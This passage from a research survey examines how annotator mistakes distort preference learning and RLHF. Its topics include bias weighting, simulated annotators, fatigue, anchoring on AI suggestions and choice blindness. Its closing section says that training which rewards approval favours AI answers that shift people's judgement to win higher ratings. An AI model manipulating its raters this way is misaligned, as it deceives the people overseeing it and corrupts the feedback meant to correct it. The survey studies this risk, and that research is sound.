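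A reward that works like a loan shows how this can happen. Suppose someone gets 1,000 for entering a room today and loses 1,111 when she leaves it tomorrow. If her discount factor γ is 0.9, the two cancel out and have no effect on what she does. An AI that assumes γ = 0.9 therefore can't tell from her behaviour whether her goals include this loan. If her γ is really 0.91, the loan would make entering the room about 11 worse for her. An AI that wrongly includes the loan in her goals might keep her out of a room she likes.

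Ruling out such strange goals in advance would avoid the problem, as long as the AI doesn't also rule out her real one. Restrictions like this may explain why the experiments gave milder results than the proofs. In the random worlds of *Human irrationality*, only three situations could carry a reward, and in each of Hong and colleagues' experiments the AI had to learn a single number. Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measured error. One reward function might give an outcome 0.001 and another −0.001. The difference is tiny, but an AI that maximized the wrong one would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

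### Giving biased choices less weight

These studies mostly concern people who carry out a task, but the same problem arises when annotators compare answers. Instead of using one β for every comparison, Horter and colleagues set a separate β for each. They asked a language model to judge how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias. If D is that probability, their larger experiment used

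β = 1 / (1 + exp(−30 × (0.4 − D)))

A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so the method gives almost no weight to choices that the judge rates as even moderately suspect. Suppose three annotators choose a biased answer and a fourth chooses the unbiased one. With β = 1 for all four, a reward model scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. With β = 0.05 for the first three and 0.95 for the fourth, it scores the unbiased answer about 2.5 higher.

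Horter and colleagues tested this on a data set of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias. Instead of using annotators, the researchers created the preferences themselves by marking the biased answer as better in a fixed share of comparisons. Before training, the language model chose the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time.

| Biased choices for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers after standard training | Unbiased answers with adjusted β |
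|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Using a lower fixed β for every comparison didn't help. Lowering β for every choice on a question likely to provoke bias didn't help either, in a smaller experiment with 205 questions. This also discards the choices of people who avoided the bias, which the method depends on. Since β never falls below zero, the method can ignore a biased choice but can't treat it as evidence for the opposite. If every annotator made the same mistake, almost no useful data would remain.

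The results also depend on the judge's accuracy. In the larger experiment, the judge identified the more biased of two answers 82% of the time, but only after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases it usually misjudged and reversed its scores for those. Adjusting β raised the share of unbiased answers by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

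Horter and colleagues found that even a poor judge did no harm, but standard training already produced so few unbiased answers that the results could hardly have gotten worse. In the example of the four annotators, a judge that confused the biased and unbiased choices would increase the biased answer's lead from 1.1 to about 4.9.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend overruling them where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. Their questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct, so they could check the model's judgments. A developer can't do this when annotators are choosing between two tones of voice, because an unusual preference may not be a mistake.

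### Simulated people who are too rational

Language models also stand in for the people themselves, as in Overman and Bayati's experiment with a simulated overseer. This works only if the models make the same kinds of mistakes as people. In 2024, researchers asked five language models to predict people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. People's actual choices correlated with that rule at only 0.48. The models were similarly rational when the researchers asked them to make the choices themselves.

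When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, its predictions became more erratic and their correlation with the rule fell to 0.28, but they were no closer to what people did.

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models generally choose in line with expected utility. But according to *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), they share some human biases even in simple choices between lotteries. Like people, they give small probabilities too much weight when they read the odds and too little when they learn the odds from experience.

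A study that replaces annotators with language models could therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic. If the simulated annotators lack a bias that real ones share, the study will make RLHF look safer than it is. The study could also underestimate a method that learns from people's mistakes, because the simulated annotators make too few of them. Researchers can check for these errors only by comparing the simulated annotators with real ones on the same task.

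Asking people whether the simulated choices look realistic is a poor way to check them, because people expect others to be more rational than they really are and so may find an overly rational simulation convincing. In a second experiment, language models read about other people's choices between sets of sweets and ranked how strongly each choice suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with people's rankings, and both closely matched a model that assumes the choosers were rational.

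## Tired and inattentive annotators

People who label data for hours may stop reading properly, whereas language models don't get tired or bored. The AI can't learn from a lapse how strongly someone prefers an answer, so a person who never lapses is a better source of information. The harm from lapses depends on what people choose when they aren't paying attention.

### Random lapses and habits

Suppose 60% of attentive annotators prefer the shorter of two answers, but 20% of all choices are lapses, made at random. The shorter answer still wins, with 58% of the votes. But its margin over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 8, so the developer needs about 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many labels to be equally sure of the result. An analysis that assumes full attention would therefore predict the right winner but be too optimistic about how many labels are needed.

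Now suppose people always pick the longer answer when they lapse. The shorter answer gets only 0.8 × 60% = 48% of the votes and loses, and collecting more labels makes the developer more confident in the wrong result. The shorter answer loses whenever more than one choice in six is a lapse.

A real habit is probably weaker than this. The table shows how common lapses must be before the shorter answer loses.

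| Chance of picking the longer answer in a lapse | If 60% prefer the shorter answer | If 52% prefer the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Never loses | Never loses |
| 60% | 50% | 17% |
| 75% | 29% | 7% |
| 100% | 17% | 4% |

A habit has to be strong and common to overturn a clear preference, but even a few lapses can decide a close vote.

### What people fall back on

Tired or inattentive annotators might habitually click the first or last answer. This does harm if everybody sees the answers in the same order. If the developer shuffles the order for each annotator, the habit has the same effect as choosing at random.

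There is little evidence that annotators have a strong habit of this kind. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a data set in which annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. But the second answer also had the higher helpfulness rating more often, by 39.3% to 33.9%, so the second answers may have been better.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, shuffled the order and found no preference for either position. They asked 300 people to compare ten pairs of chatbot answers each. The text was blurry until people moved the mouse over it, which showed what they had read. In 1.9% of trials, people uncovered less than a tenth of the words, though some of them may have skipped the trial by accident.

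Partial reading was much more common. People rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but often skipped words near the end, especially in the answer they rejected. This saves time when one answer is obviously worse, but it also favours answers that start well and go wrong later. Pairs of annotators who agreed had read 58% of the words, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. That is only slightly reassuring, since people who all skip the last paragraph can agree and still miss the same mistake.

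In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for AI systems that judge other systems' answers, people chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons. A lapse rate of about 20% would produce this figure if attentive people chose the longer answer half the time and inattentive people always did. But longer answers may also be better, in which case there may be no lapses at all. The AI judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of the same comparisons, so a preference for length can arise without tiredness.

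Two other studies suggest that the preference for longer answers is only partly a mistake. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that people comparing answers to clinical questions tended to prefer longer ones even when they weren't safer. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared answers in several languages, people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that very long answers contained gibberish, which would mean people were reading carefully enough to notice it.

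Tired or inattentive annotators may also fall back on a confident tone, but there is less evidence for this. The French government's public chatbot comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may rely on length, tone or formatting instead of reading both answers, but it doesn't measure how many do.

Treating lapses as random is therefore reasonable for position, provided the developer shuffles the answers. For length, a weak tendency to pick the longer answer is more realistic than random choice or always picking the longer one. None of these studies recorded what people chose when they were known to be inattentive, so the strength of this tendency is uncertain. If it were as strong as the overall preference for longer answers in *PRIMEAPE*, half of all choices would have to be lapses to overturn a 60% majority for the shorter answer, but only one in six to overturn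 a 52% majority.

### Does the work get worse over time?

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. The students did a short training round and then seven batches of 500. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Because the students had five labels to choose from, these scores correspond to about 94% and 68% of labels matching.

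The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

But careful work produces runs too. In the final data set, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If tweets with this mix came in random order, a perfectly attentive annotator's runs would average

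1 / (1 − 0.15² − 0.42² − 0.43²) ≈ 1.6 labels.

If 60% of a batch were neutral and 30% negative, the average run would be about 1.85 labels long. A change in the tweets could therefore explain much of the increase. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, also found that an annotator's label for one item can make her more or less likely to give the next item the same label. Long runs are a reason to check an annotator's work, but they don't prove that she has stopped reading.

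Working faster didn't explain the disagreement either. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to less than 9 by the sixth batch, but most of this speed-up came early, while agreement was still high. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth batches, when speed had levelled off.

The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share similar energy levels and standards. But the students worked close together mainly in the early batches and further apart later, as exams and deadlines approached, so the study can't separate the effect of timing from that of fatigue. The students couldn't see each other's labels,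 but three who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may have been sitting together and talking, which would make the early agreement partly artificial.

A well-known study of tired judges has a similar problem. In 2011, Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that eight Israeli judges ruled in favour of about 65% of prisoners, mostly in parole cases, at the start of a session, and almost none by the end. The rate returned to about 65% after a food break. Critics replied that the cases weren't in random order, since prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last. Andreas Glöckner later used simulations to show that part of the decline might occur because favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid long cases just before a break. A study of fatigue needs to randomize the order of the work.

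The largest study of labelling, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found almost no decline in quality. It analysed about nine million image annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and looked at workers who had completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing parts of an image | 97.9% | 96.6% |
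| Writing questions and answers about an image | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking other workers' answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Checking also became about 25% faster without becoming less accurate, so speed can be a sign of practice. About 7% of the workers describing images and 2% of those writing questions did less work without making errors, by repeating generic sentences that were true of almost any picture.

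These workers could stop whenever they liked, and those who tired of the job early aren't in the table. The study also measured change over each worker's whole time on the project, so it could have missed someone who got worse every afternoon and recovered overnight. Experiments on vigilance found a much faster decline. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its rare double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. For an annotator, finding one dangerous answer among hundreds of harmless ones is more like watching Mackworth's clock than like describing photographs.

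### When strain changes what people prefer

Fatigue might also change what people prefer when they are paying attention. In interviews for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), one annotator said that on days when they were annoyed at how sensitive everyone was, they might mark a borderline tweet as not hateful. Another had to leave the computer about every 30 minutes when labelling hate speech because the work was exhausting.

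Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit framework for detecting such effects in AI training, but they present no data. They suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They predict that this preference grows with exposure to distressing material, but only companies with records of individual annotators could test that directly.

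The mathematics shows why even a small shift could matter. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and makes people 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two answers. Its share of the vote rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53% for example, and collecting more labels doesn't change this. A reward model that fits these votes exactly scores the comforting answer 0.12 higher. Ideal RLHF training then multiplies the odds of that answer by

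exp(0.12/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. The same calculation applies to a weak habit of choosing longer answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their figures for illustration. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than from comparing chatbot answers. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of three versions of one openly available model on 200 prompts. The pilot could show whether their measurements work, but not whether stressed annotators caused any difference. Researchers would need annotators' records or an experiment that varied working conditions to show that.

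### Handing the work to a chatbot

An annotator can also save effort by letting an AI choose for her. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model when asked to summarize research abstracts. That task was unusually well suited to AI, and the estimate relied on keystrokes and a program designed to detect AI-written text.

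More recent evidence suggests the practice is much rarer across online studies as a whole. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. About 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. 5% of workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The true rate may be higher, because many of these people also used other AI services.

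Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text, but about half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones.

At a rate of 1%, this couldn't overturn a 60% majority even if the chatbot always picked the longer answer. But it could do more harm where a few workers supply most of the labels, or where many consult the same model. The labels would then share mistakes, some of which would follow a pattern. The AI judges in *PRIMEAPE* preferred longer answers, and they also favored the answer shown first. When they saw each pair in both orders, they picked whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%.

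### Catching lapses

The usual attention check states which label to select, to test whether the annotator is reading. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) included three such checks in every 30 posts and excluded anyone who failed two. This catches people who hardly read anything, but misses most people who lapse occasionally. Someone who lapses on 20% of items, and fails every check she lapses on, has about a 10% chance of failing at least two of the three checks, compared with about 90% for someone who lapses on 80% of items.

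Passing the checks doesn't guarantee useful labels either. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) describes eight applicants for a project on hate speech. One failed the checks. Another passed but agreed with the others only slightly more often than chance about whether comments were negative. That person may have misunderstood the task or had different standards.

It is hard to tell from response times whether annotators are tired or inattentive. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that annotators who are always fast may give poor labels, but the image workers got faster without getting worse. Echenique and colleagues say that standard preference data sets don't record response times, so developers often can't check them afterwards.

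Another method is to repeat some items without telling the annotator. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a figure of speech in research papers, one annotator gave 61 of 80 repeated items the same label as before, and the other gave 67. One of them also called 10.0% of the examples from 2026 papers "annoying" in the second batch, up from 5.6% in the first. The rate was steady within each batch, so her standards seem to have changed between sessions rather than gradually as she worked.

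Giving an annotator the same comparison twice reveals random lapses, but an annotator who always picks the longer answer will choose the same one both times. To detect that habit, a developer needs check questions where the longer answer is clearly worse. Repeating a comparison with the order of the answers swapped reveals a habit of choosing by position.

Breaks might prevent some lapses, but none of the labelling studies tested this experimentally. Hata and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people misjudge how much rest they need and may return to work before they have recovered. A developer could test breaks by scheduling them for randomly chosen annotators and comparing how consistently they and the other annotators answer repeated items.

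### What filtering costs

If lapses are random, removing suspect labels helps less than one might expect. With a 20% lapse rate, a developer who keeps every label needs about 1.56 times as many as with perfect attention. A filter that removed every lapse and nothing else would reduce this to 1.25 times, but if it also removed a fifth of the careful answers, the developer would again need 1.56 times as many. If lapses follow a habit, however, filtering can correct an error in the result that would remain even with more labels.

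Filters can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of 972 judgments, about 16%, because of failed attention checks, incomplete answers or other abnormal behaviour. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project that removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. Removing annotators can also change the verdict, as Ghafouri and colleagues found for judgments of harm.

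Stricter standards may make people quit rather than take more care. Hata and colleagues randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a minimum accuracy of either 70% or 96% on check questions. The stricter standard had no significant effect on accuracy. When workers could see the 96% standard and their own score, 200 of 267 quit after falling below it. Selecting people early may be cheaper, since a worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted later accuracy to within 3.4 percentage points on average.

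Preventing AI use can also backfire. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that restricting copying and pasting reduced the quality of survey data from Mechanical Turk.

Filtering by agreement can remove useful information along with mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments for most pairs of answers, kept the three most similar and dropped the 10% of tasks where even those differed widely. This raised agreement from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They then removed the 22% of samples with no clear overall preference, which raised it to 0.88. But keeping the most similar judgments would raise agreement even if everyone had chosen at random, so the increase doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. Some of the discarded disagreements were probably lapses, but others may have arisen because two answers were almost equally good or because people wanted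 different things.

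## Anchoring, framing and opinions formed on the spot

Annotators can also agree because something they all saw pulled their answers in the same direction. An AI's suggested label can do this even to people who are paying attention (anchoring), and so can the wording of a question (framing). Treating these effects as biases makes sense only if the annotator already has a settled opinion for them to distort, and she may have no opinion until somebody asks.

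### The classic experiments

In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They first judged whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who had seen 10 and 45% for people who had seen 65.

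*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations. This means that someone who has seen a high number gives a higher estimate than someone who has seen a low one about 72% of the time. But the effect was smaller or absent when the number was random, as it was in the original experiment.

Other anchoring experiments have replicated well. In one that *Ok Google* describes, people estimate how many babies are born each day in the United States after seeing a figure that is far too low (100) or far too high (50,000). Many Labs 1, a large replication project, also found that estimates moved toward the figure people had seen. *Online panels in social science research* found the same effect in estimates of the height of Mount Everest, in every group tested, including Mechanical Turk workers. The effect was smaller among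 people who had failed the study's screening, so careless reading is unlikely to be the cause. Anchoring may be weaker when people state what something is worth to them. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell, and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

Framing means that people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example, from 1981, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another had a one-third chance of saving everyone. With that wording, 72% chose the certain option. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, only 22% chose it.

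An older survey experiment, which Many Labs 1 also replicated, asked some Americans whether the country should forbid public speeches against democracy and others whether it should allow them. The share who would "forbid" the speeches was 16 percentage points lower than the share who would "not allow" them.

### How far people move towards an AI's suggestion

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on screen. In their final answers, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. A ten-second time limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48.

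Without the time limit, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with the AI's help. But Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA test. By this measure, the experts switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 29 times. No comparison group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, and practice may explain part of the improvement.

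### Better individuals, worse group

A suggestion can make every annotator more accurate and their average less accurate. Suppose one annotator's estimates have an error variance of 4, meaning that her squared error averages 4, and the AI's suggestions have an error variance of 1. All the errors are independent and lean in no particular direction. If she moves a fraction w of the way towards the suggestion, her error variance becomes

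(1 − w)² × 4 + w² × 1

For the average of 25 annotators who see the same suggestion, it is

(1 − w)² × 4/25 + w² × 1

Averaging shrinks only the first term, because all 25 share the suggestion's error.

| How far each annotator moves | Error variance of one annotator | Error variance of the average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 0.16 |
| 14% | 2.98 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 2.05 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.29 |
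| 80% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

If every annotator moves halfway toward the suggestion, each one's variance falls from 4 to 1.25, but the group's rises from 0.16 to 0.29. This bias helps groups of fewer than 12 annotators and harms groups of more than 12.

Annotators who rationally maximized the accuracy of their own answers would do even more harm. Each would move 80% of the way to the suggestion, and the variance of the group's average would rise to 0.65, about four times what it would be without the suggestion. If they knew that the developer would average their answers and tried to make that average accurate, they would move only 14% of the way. An analysis that assumes each annotator maximizes her own accuracy would therefore be too pessimistic about a group of real people who move halfway.

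A developer would not see the problem in the labels. When everybody moves halfway, the variance between annotators falls from 4 to 1. A developer who treated their answers as independent would estimate the average's error variance at 1/25, or 0.04, when it is really 0.29. *JABER* (2026), a paper on quality control for labels, says that methods that assume independent judgements can become overconfident and accept a wrong label for this reason.

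A simple remedy is to collect each annotator's answer before showing her the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling speakers in several languages, did this. The developer can then average these first answers and combine the average with the AI's answer, which gets a weight of 14% in this example. Removing the most easily anchored people is less promising. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found no reliable way to measure how susceptible a person is.

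### Labels that an AI has already filled in

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI suggestions on 410 crowdworkers who labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions. Five people labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. In the main experiment, which used discussions about Covid-19 in New York, 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed counted when workers hadn't seen its proposals, compared with 81–87% when they had. The share that all five workers chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%.

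The suggestions didn't make the work any faster, but they made GPT-4 look much better. Its F1 score, which is 1 if its labels match the workers' perfectly, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the workers had seen its suggestions. Someone who used these labels to evaluate GPT-4 could be far too optimistic about it. The suggestions also changed what the quotations appeared to show. Without suggestions, workers found 4 quotations in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, and with suggestions they found 19. We can't tell from the study which figure is closer to the truth, because the quotations have no agreed correct labels.

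An independent standard can help show whether an improvement is real. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, once alone and once with an AI's help. The AI raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, as measured against the public labels that came with the images. But the AI had learned from labels in the same collection, so a student who copied its mistakes might get credit for them.

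A radiologist and two trainees therefore graded the images again and judged 23 of them too ambiguous to grade. On the other 27, the AI raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. A student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%. The new grades are also imperfect, since the three graders often disagreed before discussing the images.

AI help seems more useful when annotators lack knowledge than when they have to judge quality or taste. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports how often different ways of labelling chatbot answers matched a set of reference labels. On objective comparisons, people with AI help matched the reference 87% of the time and people without it 81%. On subjective ones, the figures were 77% and 76%.

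People reviewing AI output catch some mistakes much more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as a wrong digit, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot. Adding more annotators wouldn't fix this, because most people miss the same difficult errors.

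Workers who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors, but a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. When workers had to supply a corrected figure for each one they rejected, they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

### The order of items and the wording of questions

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. The project gave each annotator the texts in a different random order, which turns this effect into random error. First impressions may matter less. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no difference to later answers.

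Earlier questions can also affect ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 annotators who were prompted to think about their own lived experience with 44 who were not. The prompted annotators gave higher harm ratings on average (3.12 against 2.78), and their labels varied more. The two sets of annotators also differed in which groups they thought the material targeted. We can't tell from the ratings alone whether the prompts helped people notice harm they would otherwise have missed or led them to see harm where there was none.

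Developers can also set up a task so that people's answers are easier to interpret. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short clips of a vehicle moving around a grid. In one clip the vehicle might have scored more points so far, while in the other it made better decisions on the way to a large prize. People could judge either clip to be better, depending on which standard they used, and an AI that assumes the wrong standard has a misspecified human model.

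The researchers tried to make people's choices fit the AI's model rather than changing the model. Showing people the relevant score or training them to use it brought their choices close to the model. Changing only the question also helped, but the effect was significant only in some settings. In a follow-up experiment, training for one of the models had no effect when people moved to a new task. These methods also assume that people already know what they want and only need help expressing it.

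### Answers with no opinion behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two ways that assumption can fail. A non-attitude is an answer with no opinion behind it. A constructed preference is an opinion that someone forms during the task from whatever considerations come to mind, so it might differ if the question were worded differently or asked on another day.

Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM data set where someone had scored identical chatbot replies at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 57% of the cases as non-attitudes and another 32% as constructed preferences. In one case of a constructed preference, someone gave two very different scores to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model. That reply could seem either balanced or evasive. These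 percentages describe only cases where the scores differed this much, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

Wording had a similar effect in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. When two prompts made essentially the same request, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. However, this result rests on only three pairs of prompts, which a single researcher judged to be equivalent.

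Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm. To measure consistency, they sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. Nobody was asked the same question twice. The researchers then simulated panels of five and compared the verdicts of all annotators with those of the more consistent half, who gave higher harm ratings on average than the rest.

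This measure may count careful judgement as inconsistency. Suppose a theme contains two mild prompts and two severe ones. An annotator who scores them 10, 10, 90 and 90 varies a great deal, while one who scores all four 90 looks perfectly consistent. Comparing the first annotator's variation within a theme to her variation overall doesn't solve the problem if every theme mixes mild and severe prompts, because the two will be similar. The filter could then remove people who distinguish between prompts and keep those who call everything harmful, which would also explain why the more consistent half was stricter.

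Some verdicts may also have changed simply because different people were voting. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half changed the verdict on 11 prompts, compared with 17 for the more consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this kind of filtering produces a better reward model.

### Annotators who didn't notice a swapped choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether annotators would notice if somebody changed their choices. Each of 50 people compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the comparisons, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen and asked them to explain why it was better. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness". In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of the swaps at the time.

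In 21% of cases, people justified the swapped answer using details from that answer. In another 34.5%, their reasons fitted their original choice, so they seem to have remembered something about it even though they didn't object. The remaining explanations were too vague to trace to either answer.

The experiment shows that an annotator's later explanation is poor evidence of why she chose an answer. The experiment is weaker evidence that she had no preference, because Wu swapped the answers after people had chosen, so their original choices may have been sensible. People may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or trusted the website over their own memory.

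In a separate experiment, Wu randomly swapped labels in a public data set and trained reward models on the result. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. For a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. The small model's accuracy on test comparisons fell much less, by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the narrower gap.

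Some of that shrinkage is harmless. If people pick the better answer 90% of the time, swapping 16% of the labels lowers this to 77%. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives a score gap of 1.2 instead of 2.2, but the better answer still gets the higher score.

Reversing the labels changed the small model's judgments much more when the comparisons were close. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of comparisons with the smallest gaps, the model disagreed with one trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% when Wu reversed the 30% with the largest gaps. Wording and suggestions probably influence people most when two answers seem almost equally good, so treating their effects as random noise would be too optimistic.

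### Optimistic by what standard?

Calling an analysis optimistic requires a standard for what counts as a worse result, and so far that standard has usually been people's own preferences. By that standard, the AI can't choose wrongly for someone who has no preference between two answers, but her vote can still harm others. A vote swayed by the wording can help overturn the majority among people who do have an opinion, just as a habitual lapse can.

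Preferences that people construct when asked raise a harder problem. Suppose everyone would pick A under three of four equally reasonable wordings, and B under the fourth. If the developer picks a wording at random for each person, A wins about 75% of the votes, and people look noisily rational with a mild preference for A. If everyone sees the fourth wording, B wins unanimously. It is too optimistic to assume that this unanimous vote reveals what people want if their preference is whatever they would choose across all four wordings, but the vote is correct by definition if their preference is whatever they choose when asked.

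One reply is to use repeated or reflective judgements as the standard. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predict what the person does, and fit her related attitudes. They accept that it can be reasonable to treat someone who picks A in 75% of contexts as weakly preferring A. An AI can then be right or wrong about what a person prefers even if no single answer reveals a fixed preference.

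Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats for each annotator, but this gives only a rough measure of consistency. An annotator who gives the same answer 75% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 95% on 20 items. The direction of the changes also matters. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, one annotator's repeated labels changed to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, so her inconsistency had little effect on the total number of "annoying" labels.

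People can answer consistently without answering the intended question. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give the same answers each time, even if the developer also wanted to know whether a reply was kind. To detect this, developers have to ask annotators how they understand the question or compare how different groups use the scale.

Repeated and reflective judgements can also conflict. Suppose someone picks A on seven of ten quick readings but chooses B after an hour's thought. An analysis that predicts an AI will learn to give her A is accurate if judged by her quick choices, but may be too optimistic if judged by her reflective one. The hour gives her time to notice mistakes, but her choice also depends on what she reads and whom she talks to during it. If she spends the hour talking to the AI, her final judgement is no longer an independent check on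 what the AI has learned.

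## Human judgement when an AI is trained to win approval

Talking to an AI can change how someone judges its answers, and training that rewards approval favours changes that raise the AI's ratings. This can happen without the AI planning it, because training tries many answers and reinforces those that people rate highly, whether the ratings reflect their preferences or their mistakes. A mistake that hardly matters across a fixed set of answers can determine which answer is rated highest when training searches for high ratings.

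### Picking the best-rated answer

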